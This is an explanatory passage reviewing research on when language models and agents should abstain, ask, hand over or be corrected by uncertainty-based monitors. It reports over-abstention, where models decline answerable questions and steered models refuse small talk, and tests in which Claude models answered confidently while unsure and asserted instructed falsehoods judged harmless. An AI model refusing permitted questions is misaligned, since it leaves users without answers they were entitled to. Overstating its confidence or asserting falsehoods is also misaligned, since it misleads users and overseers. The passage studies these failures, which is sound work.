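Early in training, a model solves few problems, so falling back earns more than trying, and the model soon does it on nearly every problem. This kind of training compares several attempts at the same problem, so when they all fall back, there is nothing left to compare. In a maze where an agent could try for a distant goal or walk to a nearby safe square, this happened at every tested value of $c$ from 0.3 upwards. At 0.1, the agent stopped using the safe square at all.

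Arora and colleagues avoid the trap by maximising a different quantity,

$$(1-c)\log p_S + c\log(1-p_E),$$

where $p_S$ is the probability of success and $p_E$ the probability of an error. The logarithm of $p_S$ falls without limit as success becomes rare. A model that has almost stopped trying therefore gets a strong push from any success it still has.

This changes the rule the model learns as well as how fast it learns. Suppose a model would solve a certain problem with probability $p$ and can choose only how often to try. If $p$ is at least $c$, always trying maximizes the formula. As $p$ falls below $c$, the best policy is to try gradually less often, a fraction $(1-c)/(1-p)$ of the time, which keeps the error rate on that problem at exactly $1-c$. With $c = 0.8$ and an even chance of success, the model should try 40% of the time and be wrong 20% of the time. Chow's rule, which abstains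 below a fixed confidence, would never try.

Arora and colleagues trained one model on mathematics with several values of $c$, each paired with an instruction to be more or less careful. On problems from the AIME, a difficult American competition, the instruction to be most careful cut errors from 79.1% of problems to 8.9% and lowered success by 3.1 percentage points. Success was at most 20.9% to begin with, and so at most 17.8% afterward, which means at least a third of the answers the model still gave were wrong.

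Rewarding caution also raised the win rate in Minesweeper. A model with no reward for falling back won 67.4% of games and hit a mine in 17.0%. With a fallback reward of $c = 0.5$, it won 77.4% and hit a mine in 6.0%. The model without this reward made most of its errors late in the game, when it was running out of turns and had nothing to lose by gambling. Arora and colleagues suggest that learning to play safely kept the rewarded model in positions from which it could still win.

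The mathematics-trained model learned to abstain without labels showing which questions were too hard, and some of its caution carried over to other subjects. On AbstentionBench, it scored 0.677 with the most careful instruction and 0.472 with a bolder one, on a measure that penalises both missed and unnecessary abstentions. A standard model of the same size scored 0.590.

These results seem to conflict with the October 2026 work of Zhang and colleagues, who got lower error rates by training only for accuracy and using an external filter to withhold answers. But Arora and colleagues beat a filter that used the model's stated confidence, while the best filter of Zhang and colleagues used the model's internal activity. At the same coverage, that filter's error rates were about 5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's on one reasoning model, but slightly higher on the two other models. The external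 filter has a clearer advantage in controlling how many questions the model answers. When Zhang and colleagues trained TruthRL with three different rewards for abstaining, the share of questions answered varied by less than five percentage points in eight of nine cases.

An external filter can't decide by itself what to do in the middle of a game or a long task, so the model has to learn the fallback in those settings. A plain refusal is also a poor reply to the dog owner, who could easily supply the weight. *EARS* (Xie, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes Abstain-R1, a method that uses reinforcement learning to improve both abstention and the follow-up request for clarification.

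### Declining when the answer was known

Every method for reducing guesses also makes models withhold some right answers. The small models that declined 91% of questions after seeing the words "I abstain" must have withheld many right answers, since they got 35% to 61% of questions right when they had to answer.

*Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) tests a filter that checks a model's internal state for signs that a question lacks necessary detail. It measures how often the filter declines answerable questions and how often it lets unanswerable ones through. Half of the test questions were answerable. The table shows how the results for one model, Qwen, change as the filter requires stronger evidence to decline.

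| Filter threshold | Unanswerable questions declined | Answerable questions declined | Answerable questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 89% | 73% | 26% |
| 0.5 | 86% | 64% | 32% |
| 0.9 | 78% | 48% | 42% |

The model declined almost half of the questions it could have answered, even at the strictest setting. Instructing it to abstain when appropriate worked better overall than the filter did at any threshold.

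The proportion of unanswerable questions also matters. If only one question in ten were unanswerable, the middle setting would decline about 9 unanswerable and 58 answerable questions in every hundred. Almost nine in ten refusals would be unnecessary, and users would soon learn to ignore refusals or stop using the system.

Over-abstention can spread beyond questions of fact. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment that made models abstain by adding a fixed pattern to their internal activity. Abstention rose to between 88% and 98% on ambiguous, subjective and out-of-date questions, but it also rose in small talk, from 8–14% to 64–90%. Llama normally answered "Hey man, what's up?" with a friendly reply, but with the added pattern it said there was no earlier conversation. The pattern seems to have made the models withhold replies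 whether or not they had reason for doubt.

### What developers ask of their models

The documents developers publish on how their models should behave contain rules about uncertainty. OpenAI's rule is a ranking, which Kalai and colleagues quote as "correct answer > no answer > wrong answer" and call vague. The ranking rules out treating no answer as equal to a wrong one, but it doesn't determine when a model should decline to answer. If a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, declining could be worth 0.01 or 0.99, so a model could follow the ranking while guessing at 2% confidence or while declining at 98%.

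Anthropic assesses Claude's honesty against a document it calls a constitution. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the company's report on Claude Mythos Preview, lists calibration among the requirements, including "not guessing when confidence is low". This rule scales with uncertainty, but it doesn't specify how low confidence must be before the model should stop guessing. Other listed requirements apply at any level of confidence. The model should assert only what it believes to be true, and it shouldn't create a false impression through framing or omission.

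Anthropic's report on its tests of Claude Opus 5 describes a "surprising number of cases" in which the model answered confidently despite being unsure, so its caution didn't rise with its doubt. Anthropic's tests also found that when Mythos 5.1 judged a falsehood fairly harmless, it followed instructions to assert it more often than other recent Claude models did. In effect, it treated the rule against asserting falsehoods, which should always apply, as one that depends on the stakes.

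A rule that scales with uncertainty can work only as well as the model's estimate of its confidence. A fixed rule against stating known falsehoods doesn't need a fine-grained estimate, but it doesn't help with the dog's dose, where a model may have filled in a typical weight without detecting that it was guessing.

### When a deployed agent should have asked

Xie and colleagues studied an assistant that Shopify, an e-commerce company, provides to merchants. A large model passes each request to a smaller, specialised one, for instance to find customers who visited a shop without buying anything. The smaller models tended to produce valid-looking results even when the request was ambiguous, lacked information, needed a feature they didn't have or should have gone to a different model.

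Xie and colleagues sampled about 13,850 real interactions and had a panel of language models judge them. All the judges agreed that the specialised model should have abstained in 1,086 cases, or 8%. One dissenting judge was enough to exclude a case, so the true share may be higher. This figure measures how often an agent had reason to decline or ask, but doesn't show how often it did.

They then trained the specialised models to abstain in such cases and give the reason. The large model can use that reason to ask the merchant for a missing date range or send a misdirected request elsewhere. The share of correct responses rose from 68.5% to 78.9%. Only 12% of the test requests called for abstention, so unless the training corrected the responses to nearly all of them, some of the gain must have come from better answers to ordinary requests.

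## Whether uncertainty tells an agent when to stop or seek help

Shopify's specialised models can turn down a request before doing any work. An agent working through a task with many steps may run into trouble after it has changed files or sent messages. It can then carry on, go back a step, hand over to a stronger model, ask a person or give up. To choose well, it needs to estimate how likely the whole task is to fail and how much each option would help, and its confidence in the next step isn't enough to estimate either.

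### From single steps to a whole task

Suppose an agent takes 20 steps per task, gets each step right 98% of the time, and fails the task if any step is wrong. Over 1,000 tasks, it makes about 400 errors. How many tasks it completes depends on how those errors are spread across the tasks.

| How the 400 errors fall | Tasks with an error | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| All in the same 20 tasks | 20 | 98% |
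| Independently of each other | 332 | 67% |
| Never more than one per task | 400 | 60% |

An agent that states 98% confidence at every step is perfectly calibrated in all three rows. Multiplying its step confidences gives 67% in each row, which is right only for the middle one.

Lin and colleagues use a smaller example to prove that calibration at each step doesn't guarantee calibration for the trajectory, the sequence of steps an agent takes on one task. Their agent takes two steps that depend on a single coin toss. If both steps need heads, the task succeeds half the time. If one step needs heads and the other needs tails, the task always fails. Each step succeeds half the time in both cases, so multiplying the two steps' probabilities gives a quarter, which is too low for the first case and too high for the second.

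Multiplication does work with conditional probabilities. If $\lambda_t$ is the chance that step $t$ goes wrong when all earlier steps went right, the chance that all $T$ steps go right is exactly

$$R = \prod_{t=1}^{T}(1-\lambda_t).$$

In the top row of the table, $\lambda_t$ is 2% at the first step and zero afterwards. In the bottom row, it rises from 2% to about 3% by the last step. A designer can estimate these probabilities only from runs that are still error-free, and such runs become rare in long tasks.

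Lin and colleagues measured how errors cluster in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores in which an agent types commands. They ran a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, 512 times for up to 50 steps each. They counted a step as correct if it didn't lengthen the plan an expert program would need to finish the chore. After 20 steps, 62% of runs had no errors. If errors were independent, multiplying the average accuracies of the steps would have predicted 49%, so errors tended to fall in the same runs.

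Clustering makes the multiplied figure too pessimistic, but overconfidence at each step compounds and makes it too optimistic. When the same researchers strung four separate questions together, calibration errors grew from 0.16–0.20 for single answers to 0.36–0.53 for the whole chain. Agents can also undo some mistakes, in which case even the exact formula doesn't give the chance of finishing the task.

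### Overconfidence late in a run

An agent can instead directly estimate the probability that the whole task will succeed. Lin and colleagues asked agents for this probability at every step and compared it with a predictor that used only the number of steps taken. The table shows how well each separated successful runs from failed ones, measured by AUROC.

| Agent and task | Stated confidence | Number of steps |
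|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, questions that need several searches | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 0.29 | 0.77 |

The difference in the top row is too small to be reliable. Counting steps works well in ALFWorld because successful runs finish early and failing runs use up the step limit. Llama's stated confidence was worse than chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model, ranked its runs on the search questions better than the step count did, but its stated probabilities were further from the actual success rates.

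Averaging over a run hid a large change in calibration. On the search questions, Qwen2.5-32B had an average calibration error of 0.125. Its stated chance of success was 17 percentage points too low at the first step and 32 points too high at the sixth. Recalibrating all steps together cut the average error to 0.028 but left the late overconfidence almost unchanged. In ALFWorld, the stated chance over the last ten steps was 42 points too high for Qwen3.5-9B and 83 points too high for Llama, probably because most runs still going near the limit are failing and the agents don't lower their estimates enough.

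A warning also has to come early to be useful. In ALFWorld runs with an error, the first error came about a third of the way through for Qwen and a fifth of the way through for Llama. Both models stated about 85% confidence in the action that caused it. They regained the lost progress in roughly six out of ten of these runs, but completed the task in one in ten or fewer. Lin and colleagues attribute the low completion rate to the steps the agents used to undo the damage.

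### Passing uncertain actions to a larger model

ReDAct uses a small model's confidence in single actions to decide when to pass a decision to a larger model. At each step, the small model writes out its reasoning and then picks a command. The uncertainty score that worked best, based on perplexity, is the average negative natural log probability of the command's tokens. For a command whose three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, the score is 0.13. It rises to 0.59 if the middle probability drops to 0.2. When the score exceeds a threshold, the larger model reasons about the situation from scratch and picks the command instead.

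Piatrashyn and colleagues score only the command, not the reasoning, because the command's score better separated good steps from bad ones (AUROC 0.68 versus 0.62). To set the threshold, they ran the small model alone on 100 practice tasks and chose the value that would have led to five calls per task on average. In the ALFWorld test with Qwen3-80B and GPT-5.2, the system made only about 3.6 calls per task, because help at one step changes how uncertain the small model is at later steps.

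The table compares this system with one that calls the larger model at random moments. It covers 400 ALFWorld tasks and 200 tasks in MiniGrid, where the agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a square.

| System | ALFWorld success | ALFWorld cost | MiniGrid success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-80B alone | 68.3% | $9 | 85.5% |
| With random calls to GPT-5.2 | 77.0% | $14 | 93.0% |
| With calls when uncertain | 80.8% | $16 | 95.0% |
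| GPT-5.2 alone | 78.3% | $45 | 99.0% |

In ALFWorld, the system did as well as GPT-5.2 at about a third of the cost, but in MiniGrid it did worse than GPT-5.2. Calls at random moments produced 8.7 of the 12.5 percentage points gained in ALFWorld. Choosing the moments by uncertainty added the other 3.8, which could be chance variation for this pair of models. The advantage over random calls recurred with the other pairs, and in MiniGrid the uncertainty-based system also made fewer calls (697 compared with 892).

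Most calls to the larger model in ALFWorld came late, as the small model grew less certain on an unpromising path. Late calls cost more because the larger model has to read a longer history, and they leave fewer steps in which to use its help.

### The chance of failure and the benefit of intervening

Stiffening the arm helps the passenger on the train more when the ride is less predictable. But an agent's uncertainty doesn't reliably indicate how useful help would be, because the task may already be beyond saving. When a program defers a medical scan, the doctor sees the same scan the program did, whereas whoever takes over a long task also inherits everything the agent has done so far.

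*Calibration Is Not Control* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) defines the benefit of an intervention as the expected payoff after intervening minus the expected payoff from carrying on. The table works through three invented runs using payoffs from the paper's main experiment: 1 for success, −1 for failure and 0 for quitting, with 0.05 deducted for a handover. It leaves out the experiment's small penalty for each step.

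| Chance of failure if the agent continues | Chance of success after a handover | Payoff from continuing | Payoff from handing over | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | −0.6 | 0.55 | Hand over |
| 80% | 25% | −0.6 | −0.55 | Quit |
| 30% | 95% | 0.4 | 0.85 | Hand over |

A rule that hands over the task whenever the chance of failure exceeds 50% would get the second and third runs wrong, even with perfect estimates of that chance. Chow's confidence threshold works for a single answer because the penalty for abstaining is fixed, but here the value of each alternative changes from run to run.

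Zhang and colleagues replayed ALFWorld runs to a chosen point and, from there, tried continuing, handing over to an expert and quitting. Among points with a failure score above 0.7, handing over was best in 46% of cases and quitting in 48%. The two kinds of case were mixed together along the score's range, so no threshold could separate them. Recalibrating a confidence score cut its calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006 but didn't improve the decisions based on it, because the cases stayed in the same order.

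The researchers then trained the monitoring program to predict the payoff from intervening instead of the chance of failure, and changed nothing else. Its average shortfall from the best choice fell from 0.51 to 0.09. In a further test on 300 new tasks, controllers could hand over to GPT-5.4. A controller trained on the outcomes of interventions handed over in 35% of runs and succeeded in 45%, while one based on failure risk handed over in 48% and succeeded in 37%. Even the better controller's average payoff was only 0.03 higher than that of quitting every task immediately, and the benefit was small on mathematics and search questions, where the only help was the same model checking its own work.

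Intervening can also spoil a run that would have succeeded. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, write the change in the success rate as

$$pr - (1-p)d.$$

Suppose an agent would fail a share $p$ of its tasks, and intervening would rescue a share $r$ of those failures but spoil a share $d$ of the successes. Intervening helps only if $p$ is above $d/(r+d)$.

In a 50-task pilot in ALFWorld, the agent failed 89% of tasks. Intervening rescued 12% of the failures but spoiled 56% of the successes. At those rates, intervening helps only if the agent fails more than 82% of tasks, and the expected gain in the pilot was about 4.5 percentage points. In the full test, one form of intervention produced a statistically significant gain of 2.8 points. With the pilot's rates of rescue and damage, intervening would lower the success rate of an agent that failed only 40% of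 tasks by 29 points.

Vasudev and colleagues saw losses almost that large in practice. Their program predicted failures with an AUROC of 0.94, and either undid the agent's last action or warned it that failure was likely. On a set of search questions, these interventions reduced one model's success rate from 64% to at most 38.5%.

### Trying a correction at every step

*From Uncertainty to Action* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough test of whether uncertainty can guide interventions. Two open models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-35B, each did 932 tasks once, giving 1,864 recorded trajectories. The tasks came from ALFWorld, from AppWorld, where an agent writes code to operate simulated apps, and from WebShop, where it looks for a product that matches an instruction.

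The researchers then went back to every step of every trajectory except the last. At each one, they inserted a message, let the agent continue to the end and compared the new score with the original. They did this with four kinds of message:

- a reflection by the agent's own model on its progress towards the goal
- a critique by a program that checks the work in a copy of the simulation
- the next action, written by a stronger model
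- advice from the agent's own model, which reads the run so far alongside a list of common failures

This produced about 82,000 continuations, including corrections at steps where no uncertainty score would have triggered one. At every step, the researchers computed 14 uncertainty scores from the model's token probabilities.

In AppWorld, a classifier that combined the 14 scores over a whole trajectory detected failures with an AUROC of up to 0.73 for Gemma and 0.71 for Qwen. Some of this performance may reflect the difficulty of the tasks. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026), a study of coding agents, points out that a failure predictor can score well just by recognising hard tasks. If an agent always solved half the tasks and always failed the rest, such a predictor would have an AUROC of 1 but couldn't identify a run worth restarting. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level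 Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) therefore compares successful and failed runs of the same task. Li and colleagues recorded only one uncorrected run per task for each model, so we can't tell from their AUROC whether the classifier detected bad runs or just hard tasks.

Their measurements of where a correction helps don't have this problem, because they compare steps within one trajectory. The researchers ranked the steps of each failed trajectory by an uncertainty score and by how much a correction there improved the result. With the advice messages, the two rankings had a typical correlation of only 0.15 for the best score. For every score, the correlation was negative in at least a quarter of trajectories, meaning that corrections tended to help less at the steps rated more uncertain.

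That best score was the self-check, in which the model rates whether its own output is true. Yet it was one of the weakest detectors of failure for Gemma, and for Qwen it did worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.44. So a designer who picked the score that best detects failures would probably have picked a poor guide to when to step in.

Finding an agent's first mistake doesn't show when to intervene either. In AppWorld trajectories that a correction could rescue, the first step that a judge marked as wrong usually came in the last third, while corrections helped most in the middle. Correcting a step judged wrong even helped less than correcting one judged right. The best step for intervening also depended on the kind of message. Across the four kinds, there was moderate agreement in which trajectories could be rescued but hardly any in the step at which a message could rescue them.

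Corrections harmed trajectories that were going well. In AppWorld, every kind of message sent at a randomly chosen step lowered the average score of successful trajectories, by up to 0.14 for Gemma and 0.32 for Qwen. Each task scores either 1 or 0, so the worst kind of message made Qwen fail about a third of the tasks it had solved.

### Learning where a correction helps

Li and colleagues used these outcomes to train a monitor called Value of Steering (VoS). For each step, it combines the 14 uncertainty scores with the step number to estimate how much the advice message would change the final result. It can either roll back to the step with the highest estimate after the run ends, or intervene during the run at the first step where the estimate is high enough.

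The researchers set the threshold to limit the share of successful trajectories that the monitor may disturb. For a limit of 10%, they take the highest estimate in each successful training trajectory and set the threshold so that only a tenth of these trajectories reach it. They choose the limit, between 5% and 30%, that gives the best results in training. New tasks may differ from the training tasks, so the monitor may exceed the limit on them.

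Suppose an agent succeeds in 65% of tasks, and correcting a trajectory that would have succeeded makes it fail 32% of the time. Correcting every trajectory would lower the success rate by 21 percentage points, before counting any failures that correction turns into successes. If the monitor is limited to correcting a tenth of the trajectories that would have succeeded, the drop is about 2 points. This limit controls how often the monitor disturbs a good trajectory, but not how much damage a correction does.

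The percentages in the table are success rates for AppWorld and ALFWorld. For WebShop, they are scores for how well the purchase matched the instruction.

| Agent and tasks | No correction | Corrected during the run | Rolled back afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, AppWorld | 69.0 | 73.6 | 73.4 |
| Qwen, AppWorld | 65.5 | 66.6 | 66.5 |
| Gemma, ALFWorld | 74.5 | 82.6 | 85.2 |
| Qwen, ALFWorld | 52.5 | 71.1 | 78.4 |
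| Gemma, WebShop | 66.7 | 72.6 | 72.3 |
| Qwen, WebShop | 62.5 | 65.6 | 67.1 |

The average gain over all 12 results is 7.8 points. Qwen in ALFWorld accounts for almost half of the total, and without it the average is 4.9. Some of the gain comes from giving the agent another attempt. In ALFWorld, going back to the same step helped even without adding a message. After subtracting that effect, Gemma's gain from rolling back falls from 10.7 points to 5.0 and Qwen's from 25.9 to 17.3.

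The monitor beat the strongest of five earlier uncertainty-based methods in 11 of the 12 comparisons, by 2.9 points on average. Li and colleagues allowed ReDAct's trigger only one correction per trajectory, and it gained at most half a point in AppWorld. Corrections could also do harm. Correcting every trajectory once lowered Qwen's success in AppWorld by 9.9 points, and removing the monitor's limit on corrections reduced its gain in nine of the 12 cases.

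Li and colleagues compared training the same monitor to predict failure with training it to predict benefit from the measured effects of corrections. With rollback, the monitor trained on failure raised Gemma's success in AppWorld from 69.0% to only 69.3%, while the one trained on benefit raised it to 73.4%. For corrections during the run, the results were much closer, at 72.5% and 73.6% respectively. The uncertainty scores therefore did contain information about where help would be useful, but the monitor had to learn to extract it from examples of help succeeding and failing.

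### Stopping, asking a person and acting outside a simulation

These results come from two open models of moderate size, so they may not carry over to the strongest agents. The monitor also needs token probabilities, which many companies don't provide. Stated confidence was a poor substitute. Gemma's stated confidence was at the maximum for 86% of its steps in AppWorld, and a monitor that used only stated confidence achieved at most about a third of the gain there.

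Li and colleagues didn't test stopping, since all their corrections kept the agent working. Most of their scoring treats an abandoned task the same as a failed one, but outside a simulation, an agent that stops may avoid sending a payment to the wrong account. Zhang and colleagues do include quitting and give it a better payoff than failure. Stopping can also save computation. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* describes a system that cut token use by 15% to 20% by restarting unpromising runs, with a false-alarm rate of 5%.

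An agent can also ask a person, who may have information that no model has. Lin and colleagues describe a method that picks the question whose answer should most reduce uncertainty about what the user wants, and asks it only if the reduction is worth the interruption. Suppose a shop owner asks for last month's best customers. The agent is evenly split on whether "last month" means the calendar month or the past 30 days, and 90% sure that "best" means highest spending. By this measure, it should ask about the dates, which would remove one bit of uncertainty, while asking about "best" would remove only about half a bit. But if both date ranges give nearly the same list, asking what "best" means is more useful, because the benefit of a question depends on what the agent would do differently after each answer.

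A designer would need separate data on when a person's help improves the result, since even the four kinds of automatic message in Li and colleagues' experiment worked best at different steps. Such data are hard to collect outside a simulation. The researchers could restore every simulated app and shop to an earlier state and try again, but an agent that has emailed a real customer can't go back and see whether asking first would have helped.
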